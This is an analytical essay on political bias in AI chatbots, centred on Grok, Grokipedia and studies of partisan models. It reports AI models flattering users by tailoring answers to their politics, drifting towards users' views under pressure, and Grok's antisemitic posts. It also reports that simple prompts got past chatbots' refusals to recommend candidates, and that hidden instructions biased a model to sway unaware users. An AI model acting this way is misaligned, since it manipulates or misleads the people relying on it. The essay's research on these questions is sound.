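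There is also evidence against close control. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Musk wanted to control Grok but that it produced answers critical of him and his positions every day. About a third of the answers in the Times's test moved away from Musk's side. Musk's opinions probably influenced which answers xAI tried to change and sometimes what replaced them, but xAI never managed to make Grok agree with him generally. For the rebalancing argument, the choice of which answers to change matters more than the success rate. Musk's publicised complaints were about answers he disliked, and a process that starts from those complaints has no step for checking whether the model already agrees with him too much.

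### Grok 4.20 and the flat "no"

In early 2026, xAI promoted a test version of Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI, and Musk and his supporters offered its answers to short political questions as proof. Besides the question about stolen land, Fox News described two that required a yes-or-no answer.

| Question | Grok | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Donald Trump racist? | No | No yes-or-no answer | No yes-or-no answer | No yes-or-no answer |
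| Was Trump right to authorise the 2026 strike on Iran? | Yes | No | Too nuanced for either | Too nuanced for either |

Katie Miller, a podcast host and former adviser to the government's cost-cutting office, DOGE, wrote that the Iran answers made it clear which AI the American military should use. She was praising decisiveness, not neutrality. Grok supported Trump on the strike, and ChatGPT opposed him. Grok's "yes" is as good evidence of a political lean as ChatGPT's "no". By that standard, the two models that declined to choose are the neutral ones.

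Musk's complaint that other models equivocate has merit where the evidence is clear, such as on vaccines and autism. But whether the strike on Iran was right depends on predictions about its consequences and on how much risk to accept for what purpose. Anyone who answers in one word makes those judgements without stating them.

The question about Trump is a closer call, because Grok's defenders could say that "no" is the proper default for an accusation nobody has proved. A model that followed this rule for everyone would at least be consistent. But people who agree about what Trump has said and done still disagree about whether to call it racist, and the other models didn't accuse him of anything by declining to pick a word. Testing whether Grok applies the rule consistently would require asking it the same question about prominent Democrats, several times and in the same format. None of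 the examples Fox News described includes such a comparison, and supporters who post screenshots can choose the ones that suit them.

The marketing also fits badly with xAI's earlier rules. After the antisemitic posts, the company told Grok that when a subjective political question came with a required answer format, it could ignore the format and pursue a "non-partisan viewpoint". Claude and Gemini did roughly this on the Iran question. xAI may have had good reasons to change its policy by 2026, but it had once allowed Grok to avoid the kind of forced answer that it then advertised as truth-seeking.

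The slogan didn't describe the next version very well either, since Grok 4.3 still gave left-only answers slightly more often than right-only ones in the Post's test. The company Vetto got a more favourable result for Grok on its own neutrality benchmark. A model played users of varied politics in 54 scenarios, each a conversation of 26 to 30 messages, and a panel of four models judged the answers. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time on a single attempt, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 30%.

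Gemini's last place is surprising because it presented both sides almost every time in the Post's test. The difference is probably that the Post asked single questions, while Vetto tested long conversations and found that the most common failure was drifting towards the user's opinion under sustained pressure. If the result holds up, xAI may have largely fixed the compliance that Musk blamed in July 2025. But a model can resist a user's opinion without being neutral itself. The benchmark also needs independent confirmation, because it comes from one company and uses models as both users and judges.

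### How much control a short instruction gives

xAI's instructions were powerful in the sense that a few sentences changed Grok's answers within days. They gave xAI much less control over which answers changed and by how much. Czopek quotes Alex Mahadevan comparing the instruction to a dial: if you turn up political incorrectness, "you're going to get a flood of politically incorrect posts". The comparison is apt for the antisemitic posts but too simple for the Times's results, because a dial wouldn't move answers on taxes one way and answers on abortion the other.

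The split may have occurred because the July changes pushed Grok in two directions. xAI told Grok to distrust the media, but also to be more independent and, after the antisemitic posts, to trust its own "knowledge and values". Those values came from its training, which had given Grok a left lean on social issues, so telling Grok to rely on them could have strengthened the answers Musk disliked. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the direction in which the answers moved better than the idea that social answers were hard to change, since in that case they would not have moved.

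Work on other models also suggests that the effect of an instruction is hard to predict. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) measured how far they could shift models' answers to 200 yes-or-no questions, half on economic freedom and half on personal freedom. They used the system prompt to make each model act as a political consultant, once on the left and once on the right, and compared the two sets of answers. Most models' answers, including GPT-4.1's, barely changed, and the changes were often in inconsistent directions. Adding positions to take on nine topics, such as vaccine mandates and immigration, made little difference.

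A few models behaved differently. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a small Gemma model shifted markedly on both kinds of question, while a Mistral model shifted mainly on personal freedom. An owner therefore can't assume that a prompt will have the same effect on a model's successor. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in the middle of its July changes, which would have made the results even harder to predict.

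Bianchi and colleagues had more success when they put the politics into the user's message, showing each model four political questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers before the test question. This produced substantial shifts, especially on economic freedom and in larger, newer models. The result agrees with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that a few words about the asker's politics can change a model's answers substantially, and it suggests that an owner's standing instructions compete with what users write.

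The economic result also resembles the Times's finding that Grok moved right mainly on government and the economy. This is only suggestive, because Bianchi and colleagues didn't test Grok and their questions measured support for freedom rather than for a party. When they reversed the wording so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in unexpected ways. Some of the apparent political shift may therefore have been a change in how readily the models said yes.

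An owner who wants more precise control can retrain the model, as xAI said it would do to stop Grok from consulting Musk's opinions. But someone still has to decide what each answer should be. Musk's request for politically incorrect facts shows how badly that decision can go when the owner leaves it to people who share his complaint. Outsiders can at least read a prompt, and xAI can withdraw it in an afternoon, whereas users can see only the answers when a company trains the same preference into the model.

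## Grokipedia as a test of correction

In October 2025 xAI extended the rebalancing argument from a chatbot to an encyclopedia. Musk had promised that Grokipedia, whose articles Grok writes, would be a "massive improvement over Wikipedia", then delayed it to "purge out the propaganda", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. *Elon Musk Launches AI-Powered Grokipedia as Rival to Wikipedia* (Fredly, 2025) reported that he claimed at the launch that even version 0.1 was better than Wikipedia.

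Grokipedia is a cleaner test of the argument than Grok's chat answers. Nearly every article at launch had a Wikipedia article with the same title, and Musk said his team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. Researchers can therefore compare the two versions article by article to see which way the text shifted and whether the pattern of changes fits the fault Musk alleged.

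Grok kept much of Wikipedia's text. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 99.8% of the 885,279 articles that xAI published at launch. About 56% carried a notice that the content came from Wikipedia, and these closely resembled the originals. Grok had changed the others more. Among articles on subjects Wikipedia classes as controversial, 93% lacked the notice.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found signs of a mass rewrite of Grokipedia on 14 March 2026 and reported that its articles stopped changing in late April. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reports that updates had resumed by the end of September, when xAI released version 0.3. The site had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June. DiResta and Robertson also quote a count of roughly 356,000 citations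 to Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, compared with about 25 million to Wikipedia.

### Musk's case against Wikipedia

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* quotes a December 2024 post in which Musk told people to stop donating to "Wokepedia" until it restored "balance to their editing authority". He later argued that Wikipedia becomes an extension of the established news media's propaganda because it accepts those media as a valid source.

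This is a reasonable account of how a lean could arise without anyone intending it. If newspapers lean left and editors have to rely on them, the articles will probably lean left. Wikipedia does rely heavily on newspapers. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 40 mainstream media outlets among Wikipedia's 100 most-cited websites and 29 among Grokipedia's.

There is also some evidence that Wikipedia leans left. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* summarises a 2012 study by Greenstein and Zhu, who found bias in many articles on American politics, though its amount and direction changed over time. In 2024 Rozado found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia to mention right-of-centre public figures in more negative terms than left-of-centre ones. Negative words don't prove unfairness, since an accurate article about a scandal will contain plenty of them. But Musk's complaint has some basis, and an encyclopedia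 that treated conservatives somewhat more kindly than Wikipedia does could be a fair response to it.

### A shift or a stretch

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to members of the current Congress. It covers 1,162 pairs of biographies collected in February 2026 and 1,614 collected in November, five days after the midterm elections.

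They split each biography into sentences and ran every sentence through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. For each sentence, the classifier estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and, separately, the probability that the author supported liberals. A biography's lean is its average conservative estimate minus its average liberal estimate, so a positive number means that the author sounds conservative. The shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's.

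In the February sample, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies had moved to the right, by 0.126 on average. The 590 Democratic biographies had hardly moved on average (0.001), and 53% had moved right. The average shift was 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of which were about people outside American politics. Grok's rewriting therefore didn't push biographies in general to the right. The November figures for the same politicians were almost identical, despite the March rewrite.

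So far, this could be a correction. If Wikipedia is unfair to Republicans and fair to Democrats, a good correction would change Republican biographies and leave Democratic ones alone. Testing this requires comparing politicians within each party, which Koch and Posztos did for the 1,022 who had voted in Congress. Political scientists use those votes to calculate a DW-NOMINATE score, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

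On both encyclopedias, the author sounds more conservative as the politician's score rises. On Wikipedia the lean rises by 0.210 for each unit of the score. Three simple kinds of correction would each leave a different mark on that line:

- Moving every biography to the right by the same amount would raise the whole line and leave its slope at 0.210.
- Removing a bias against Republicans as a party would raise the Republican part of the line and leave the Democratic part where it was.
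- Making the author's apparent politics depend less on the subject's would flatten the line.

Grokipedia's line does none of these, because its slope is 0.437, about twice Wikipedia's. The steeper slope also appears within each party taken separately, so it isn't just a jump between Democrats and Republicans. Subtracting one line from the other gives the average shift for a politician with a given score:

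shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

The shift is zero at a score of −0.067 ÷ 0.227, or about −0.3. The table compares this formula's predictions with a uniform correction of 0.067. A minus sign means the biography moves left.

| Politician's voting score | Uniform correction | Grokipedia's average shift |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | +0.067 | −0.069 |
| −0.3 (liberal) | +0.067 | −0.001 |
| 0 (centre) | +0.067 | +0.067 |
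| +0.3 (conservative) | +0.067 | +0.135 |
| +0.6 (very conservative) | +0.067 | +0.203 |

The Democratic average stayed level because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Grokipedia's biographies sound more liberal than Wikipedia's for politicians to the left of −0.3 and more conservative for everyone else. Its biographies of Democrats are more political in both directions, raising the classifier's estimate of support for conservatives by 0.044 and for liberals by 0.043.

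The constant of 0.067 is the only part of the formula that looks like a correction of a left lean, and its value, unlike the slope's, depends on where the voting scale puts its zero. Whether a uniform shift to the right improves an encyclopedia depends on how far left it started, which is debatable. But even a large left lean in Wikipedia would not be a reason to make the biographies of the most liberal politicians sound more liberal.

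### Describing a politician and siding with one

A defender of Grokipedia can reasonably reply that Wikipedia may be too bland. If its biographies play down what politicians believe, articles that describe those beliefs properly will sound more conservative when they are about conservatives and more liberal when they are about liberals. The difference would then reflect better information rather than bias.

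The classifier can't settle this because it doesn't distinguish describing a position from taking it. Koch and Posztos acknowledge the problem and give an example that can be read either way. Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 that banned abortion once doctors can detect a heartbeat. Wikipedia reports the signing and what the law does, and Grokipedia adds that DeWine is a "longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the chance that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

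The added words are true and informative about DeWine, but they are also the words his supporters would choose. His opponents would more likely call him anti-abortion. Koch and Posztos see framing in this sentence, which seems right, but a program whose score jumps from nearly zero to nearly one over such a phrase is a crude measure of framing.

They checked whether length explained the result, since Grokipedia's longer articles could leave more room for policy. The ratio between the slopes held up in the third of pairs closest in length. They also counted phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress, a method that uses no language model, and found more of them in Grokipedia's Republican biographies. That confirms the change in wording, but an article that described a Republican's platform in more detail would also contain more of these phrases. To tell the difference, people would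 have to read the sentences and mark which ones take sides.

Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Törnberg and Schimmel found that chatbots adopt the politics of whoever seems to be asking, and a model might plausibly also adopt the politics of the person it is writing about. If so, xAI need not have asked for the stretch, and another company's model might produce the same one. Nobody has tested this by having another model write the same biographies.

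Koch and Posztos found no evidence that Grokipedia, which Musk controls, gives extra help to Republicans in races where his political committee spent money. The committee, America PAC, reported spending more than $270 million in the 2024 and 2026 elections. The study compared 27 Republicans in races where it had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had spent nothing. The biographies of the first group had moved right by 0.172 and those of the second by 0.156, a difference well within the range of chance. The groups are small, but the result rules out an extra shift of more than about 0.07, roughly half the shift for the other Republicans.

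Koch and Posztos add that Grokipedia was no more likely to edit articles about Republicans in those races during the campaign. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because edits stopped across the whole site from late April until September. Still, the main comparison is evidence against crude favouritism towards candidates. It doesn't test whether Grokipedia favours Musk's opinions, which Republicans in both groups often share.

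### Four AI judges

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* instead examines how fairly each article treats its subject. For the paper, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie of Ghent University collected 1,394 pairs of articles in March 2026, after the mass rewrite. The subjects had served in the governments of 145 countries, and only 75 were American. Four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

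The judges rated Grokipedia's articles biased in 39% of ratings and Wikipedia's in 29.7%. Claude accounts for much of that gap, because it was by far the strictest judge and its ratings differed most between the two encyclopedias. Without Claude, the shares would be about 24% and 18%. Still, every judge rated Grokipedia's articles biased more often than Wikipedia's, including Grok, which rated 914 of Grokipedia's articles neutral and 976 of Wikipedia's.

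Grok rated Wikipedia slightly more favourably than Grokipedia, so it didn't favour its own work. The Ghent researchers take this as a sign that the articles are slanted, rather than the models judging them. But in the New York Times's test, Grok without its political instructions answered much like ChatGPT, so it may have judged the articles with the same lean as other models.

To find out whom the bias favours, the researchers used expert scores for each politician's party on nine dimensions. The table shows five. Each figure is the change in rating, on a scale from −2 to +2, when a party scores one standard deviation higher on that dimension and the same on the other eight. A positive figure means kinder treatment.

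| The politician's party is more... | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| right-wing on economics | −0.005 (not significant) | +0.221 |
| in favour of LGBT equality | +0.077 | −0.095 |
| in favour of women's equality at work | +0.005 (not significant) | −0.050 |
| open to immigration | +0.036 | +0.026 (not significant) |
| committed to democratic norms | +0.038 (not significant) | +0.119 |

The results give Musk some support, because Wikipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from socially liberal parties. On LGBT equality, cancelling that tilt would have required a change of 0.077. Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia by 0.172, more than twice as much, and has a slightly larger tilt in the opposite direction. On economics, the judges found no tilt in Wikipedia to correct, and Grokipedia has the largest tilt in the table. The effects are all modest on a scale from −2 to +2,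 but they don't look like a return to the middle.

These results also weaken the idea that Grok writes in supporters' voices, at least for the left. If it did so for everyone, it should have treated politicians from left-wing parties more kindly too, and the economic figure would be near zero. Both studies may be right, since they cover mostly different people and measure different things. An article can focus on a left-wing politician's most radical positions, which might lead a classifier to rate it as left-wing, and still treat her harshly. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that the introduction to Grokipedia's article on Pramila Jayapal, a progressive member of Congress, mentioned the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state".

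The main weakness of the Ghent study is that the models it used as judges may share a political bias. Most of them lean left in other tests, and if they do so here, they will rate a fair article about a conservative as flattering. True neutral would then be to the right of the judges' zero, so Wikipedia would be more slanted than the table suggests and Grokipedia less. The same judges rated both encyclopedias, so the difference between the two is more reliable than either one's distance from neutral. Nobody has yet compared the ratings with those of human readers.

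The judges' definition of neutrality was adapted from Wikipedia's own rules, which could have favored Wikipedia. When the researchers repeated 100 pairs without the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. This check addresses the wording of the test but not what the models had already learned. Wikipedia is a standard part of their training text, so they may well use its tone as the benchmark for a neutral encyclopedia.

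Koch and Posztos don't claim to know where neutral is. They interpret only the differences between the encyclopedias, because the classifier's absolute scores mean little for this kind of prose. Comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia doesn't assume that Wikipedia is neutral, and an article that moves away from Wikipedia may be moving towards fairness. One earlier study, described in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, found left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia and so closer to the centre. It covered only six pairs of articles, all from version 0.1. Someone who thinks Wikipedia is far to the left can accept every measurement here and still prefer Grokipedia's account of most Republicans. But he can't explain the movement at the liberal end as rebalancing, or a tilt on economics where the judges found none before.

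### Which articles Grok rewrote, and from what

Musk's complaint was about sources, so Grokipedia's sources are a fair test of his remedy. Grokipedia cites more sources than Wikipedia does, and in some ways they are more scholarly. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among its 100 most-cited, compared with two for Wikipedia. But Grokipedia also cites much worse sources. Among Grokipedia articles without the Wikipedia notice, 11.7% cited a source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles.

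Musk could object that he disputes those editors' judgement. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, an arm of the organisation that runs Wikipedia, although he did this research independently. However, the result was similar with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings. Websites in the lowest-scoring group made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's. They include the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which Grokipedia cites 42 times, and the conspiracy site InfoWars, which it cites 34 times. Wikipedia cites neither.

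Grokipedia also linked to 1,050 public conversations with Grok. One is cited for a claim near the start of its article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. It began when a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and ended with Grok describing some of the material as solid and some as speculative. Even if newspapers are flawed sources, a conversation like this is no better.

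Some rewritten articles take sides on the dispute that gave rise to Grokipedia. Its article on media bias in the United States defines the term as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of the major outlets, so the definition already assumes that the media lean left. The Wikipedia passage that Triedman and Mantzarlis compare it with is a history of the press since the 18th century. The article on Keir Starmer, the British politician, includes a criticism that Musk had made of his time as chief prosecutor. Triedman and Mantzarlis warn that they read too few articles closely to generalise from such cases.

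Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, looked for the same thing on a larger scale and found less of it. In articles on American politics, world politics and conspiracy theories, the story was mostly the same in both encyclopedias, with the same people in the same relationships. Rewriting can still change an article's tone a good deal without changing its outline. The language differed in how much it praised people or stressed conflict, but only on some topics.

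Hadad and colleagues also found that Grok was most likely to rewrite the articles with the most references and the most recent edits and disputes on Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis similarly found that Grok rewrote articles in Wikipedia's top quality grades far more often than poor ones. These are odd articles to choose for correcting bias, because research cited by Koch and Posztos found that Wikipedia articles become less biased as more people revise them. Grok seems to have concentrated on the articles that had already been corrected the most. People also fight over these articles, which may be why xAI cared about them.

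xAI replaced that crowd of editors with Grok. Readers of Grokipedia can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them, and by early 2026 it was also proposing most of them, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). If Grok has a slant, the editor that reviews its articles has the same one. When DiResta and Robertson examined the system in August, about 13,000 suggestions were waiting for an answer.

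## Whether opposing models offset each other

An owner whose model isn't neutral can still defend it as a counterweight. On this version of the rebalancing argument, it doesn't matter if Grok leans right or Grokipedia is more favorable to economic conservatives, because most other models lean left and people are better off with access to both leanings.

The best argument that opposing models offset each other comes from newspapers. Many American cities once had an openly Democratic newspaper and an openly Republican one. Neither was balanced, but readers knew where each paper stood, and each had a good reason to print what its rival left out. A city with one paper that everybody took to be impartial had no such check. Chatbots could be worse than that single paper, because companies train them on similar text and they probably omit similar things. A rival chatbot that leans the other way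 at least shows people that another answer exists. Mill made much the same argument for one-sided advocates, and people can accept it without believing in a neutral point.

But the word "offset" implies a sum, and people can check whether it works out.

### How far a small model has to lean

Suppose each model has a lean between −1, where every answer is one-sided to the left, and +1, where every answer is one-sided to the right. The average lean of the answers people receive is each model's lean (*l*) multiplied by its share of use (*s*), added up over all the models:

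average lean = *s*₁*l*₁ + *s*₂*l*₂ + …

If lean is scored from −1 (every answer is one-sided to the left) to +1 (every answer is one-sided to the right), models with 90% of use and a lean of −0.3 contribute 0.9 × −0.3 = −0.27 to the average across all use. An opposing model with the other 10% would need a lean of +2.7 to offset this. Even if it had the maximum lean of +1, the average would still be −0.17.

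More generally, if the other models lean left by *l* and the counterweight has a share *s*, it must lean right by *l*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Setting this to 1, the largest possible lean, gives the smallest share that can work, *l*/(1 + *l*), or about 23% when *l* is 0.3. The last column of the table gives the average distance from zero, in either direction, for people who each use only one model.

| Counterweight's share of use | Lean it needs | Average distance from zero |
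|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 (impossible) | – |
| 23% | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Real usage shares make offsetting look harder. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, which uses the company's own panel of chatbot conversations, reports that 70–85% of the people who asked about the parties or the midterm elections did so on ChatGPT. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 had a net left lean of 77 points, or −0.77 on this scale. At a 70% share, that contributes −0.54 to the average, so all the other chatbots together would need an average right lean of 1.8, when the maximum is 1. This is close to a worst case, given the Post's 30-word limit. Still, the average would move by 0.49 if OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's lean to the 0.07 that Gemini had in the same test, but by only 0.30 if every rival went from neutral to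 entirely right-wing.

The models' combined lean also varies by country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on the issues of that year's Swedish election. Their answers tended towards the positions of the Social Democrats, the largest party, except for Grok's, which were tied between the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the prime minister's right-wing party. An owner who sets one lean for the whole world can't offset the other models correctly in both Sweden and the United States.

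### What an average of zero hides

In the example, everyone's answers were 0.3 from zero before the counterweight existed. Once a counterweight with 23% of use brings the average lean to zero, the average person who uses one chatbot gets answers 0.46 from zero. In general, this distance is 2*l*(1 − *s*), which is larger than the original lean *l* whenever the counterweight's share of use *s* is less than half. A minority counterweight that brings the average lean to zero therefore makes the average user's answers more one-sided.

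Defenders can reply that people are meant to consult both models. Someone who splits their questions equally between a model at −0.3 and one at +0.3 gets a balanced mixture. But if the second model is at +1 to make up for its small market share, the same person's average is +0.35. A model slanted enough to balance the market therefore overcorrects for people who consult both, as Mill intended.

### Forced choices in the 2026 midterms

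A study from October 2026 comes close to the extreme case. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and instructed them to name one candidate without hedging. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, which draws on TechCrunch's report, Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. They named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

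If half of all voters had used each model, the recommendations would have divided almost evenly between the parties, but each model would have recommended its usual party to nearly every voter who used it. There is little sign that the models' rare exceptions reflected the quality of the candidates. If each model had departed from its usual party at random, at the same rate, the two would still have agreed in about a tenth of races.

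Local opinion made some difference. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), another summary of TechCrunch's report, says GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Parikh also said Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as sexual harassment claims.

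OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and said that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Both companies' consumer apps did decline in Convovo's first test. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes similar published commitments by several companies to give factual or neutral information about candidates, but does not test whether their products comply.

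The objection has some merit, because the 97% doesn't describe what ChatGPT's users normally see. It also weakens the counterweight argument, since if ChatGPT recommends nobody, Grok has no recommendation to offset. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the refusals and produced largely the same choices. He also expects the leans to show up in more general conversations, for example about which issues matter most. This second point is stronger, because when the models searched the web, GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok more often looked up their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A voter who asks either model to compare candidates could get an accurate answer that covers mainly one party's favourite subjects.

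*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 8% of American adults use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. IBTimes UK adds that 40% of that group, or about 3% of all adults, wanted help deciding how to vote. These low numbers limit how much either model could have affected the midterms, except perhaps in very close races.

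A smaller test suggests that the two leans have different causes. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races, chose the Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok declined to choose in 27 and chose the Democrat in three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. In the main test, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

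This doesn't establish that anyone at Grok's maker chose the Republican lean. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read. Parikh suspects hidden instructions, but the text could just as well be a guide to using Grok's search tools. Grok's sources aren't uniformly conservative either. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited on the 2026 Senate races, and reported that Grok "loves reading the New York Times".

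A lean that comes from search results can also change quickly. Rowley (2024), in *The AI Chatbots Are Rooting for Kamala*, asked five chatbots, including Grok, whether Trump or Harris had the right policies on a range of issues, and they nearly always chose Harris. In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket for a sample Virginia ballot. These few screenshots from annoyed partisans don't measure anything, but anyone who consulted Grok that autumn as a counterweight to ChatGPT may have received answers that favored the same side.

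### Which chatbot people choose

Opposing models offset each other only if people hear from both sides, and some evidence suggests that people would choose the model on their own side. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

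The sorting is strong but uneven. In a population with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, these rates would give the left-leaning chatbot two-thirds of the users. The right-leaning one would have to lean twice as far to bring the average lean across users to zero, and most of its users would already be conservative. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, so they would still see left-leaning answers. The experiment also offered a simpler choice than people face in real life, where they may use whichever chatbot comes with their phone or their employer's software.

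Hall is more optimistic about what people want. In Free Systems, he writes that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want sycophantic AI that keeps them in an echo chamber. But the people in his study rated answers without knowing which model wrote them. People may prefer a fair answer when they see one and still choose a chatbot by its reputation.

Users of the same chatbot can also end up in separate political camps. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) put typical Republican or Democratic opinions into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers changed to suit the politics ChatGPT had inferred, even recommending church-going. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that a chatbot might select material that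 reinforces what someone already thinks, so that they become more confident without learning much.

Grok seems to adapt its answers to conservatives more than to liberals. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed before asking a question. Grok adapted its answers to conservatives but gave liberals centrist ones. After a conservative user had discussed abortion, it also adapted its answer on gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned. The study also compared two versions of Grok on abortion and found that Grok 4.3 had stopped accommodating liberals but still accommodated conservatives.

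A liberal who tries Grok may therefore get a usefully more moderate answer than another chatbot would give, while a conservative gets agreement. If conservatives are more likely to use Grok, it leans further right for most of its users than a test with an anonymous user would suggest, and the sum above should use that higher figure.

### Whether leaning chatbots change opinions

This matters mainly if a chatbot's politics influence the people who use it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to use a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers created the bias with hidden instructions and didn't tell participants that the model might be biased.

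In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics, one that liberals usually support and one that conservatives usually support, before and after discussing each with the chatbot. The topics included covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. On the conservative topics, the odds of a larger move to the right were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative model as for Democrats who used the neutral one. On the liberal topics, they were about four times as high in each party. The liberal model also reduced support for the conservative topics in both parties.

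It had no extra effect on the liberal topics, because the neutral model had already moved people to the left on those. The neutral model refused to take a stance on 76% of the Political Compass statements. The owner of a counterweight model could reasonably cite this as evidence that a model can influence people's opinions without stating its own.

In the second task, each participant played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. The table gives the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot had politics opposite to their own.

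| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 (could be chance) |

These are large changes for a conversation that averaged about five exchanges. The largest budget changes were among people whose model had politics opposed to their own. Republicans who used the conservative model didn't move significantly further right on conservative topics, probably because they already agreed with it. These results don't support the statement in Fisher and colleagues' discussion that people shifted even more when the model's politics matched their own.

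That pattern supports the case for rebalancing, since a model with the opposite politics can move a partisan towards the middle. The partisan versions used the same persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, such as safety or equality, so someone who heard both would have learned more of the relevant arguments. But the researchers assigned the models at random, and people who choose their own would use the opposing one less often.

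Telling people about the lean may not protect them. Only 54% of those with a biased model recognised the bias, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. This is weak evidence that awareness makes no difference, because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed. It still counts against the view that a counterweight is harmless as long as its owner declares the lean. The study also measured opinions immediately after the conversation, on topics most people had hardly thought about, with a model that is now very old. Views on abortion or immigration are probably harder to change.

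*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) suggests another way partisan chatbots could be useful. In its experiment, GPT-4.1 played a Democrat or a Republican who either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, for example when a Republican chatbot agreed with a Democratic participant. A model that reliably takes its own side to offset an opposing model doesn't defy expectations in this way.

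### Owners and audiences in older media

Research on television suggests that a slanted source can have lasting effects. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Many conservatives saw the channel as a counterweight to the older networks. It gave the country a second point of view, but viewers who switched to Fox completely had exchanged one slant for another. Broockman and Kalla later paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN for a month and found that they learned things and moderated some of their views.

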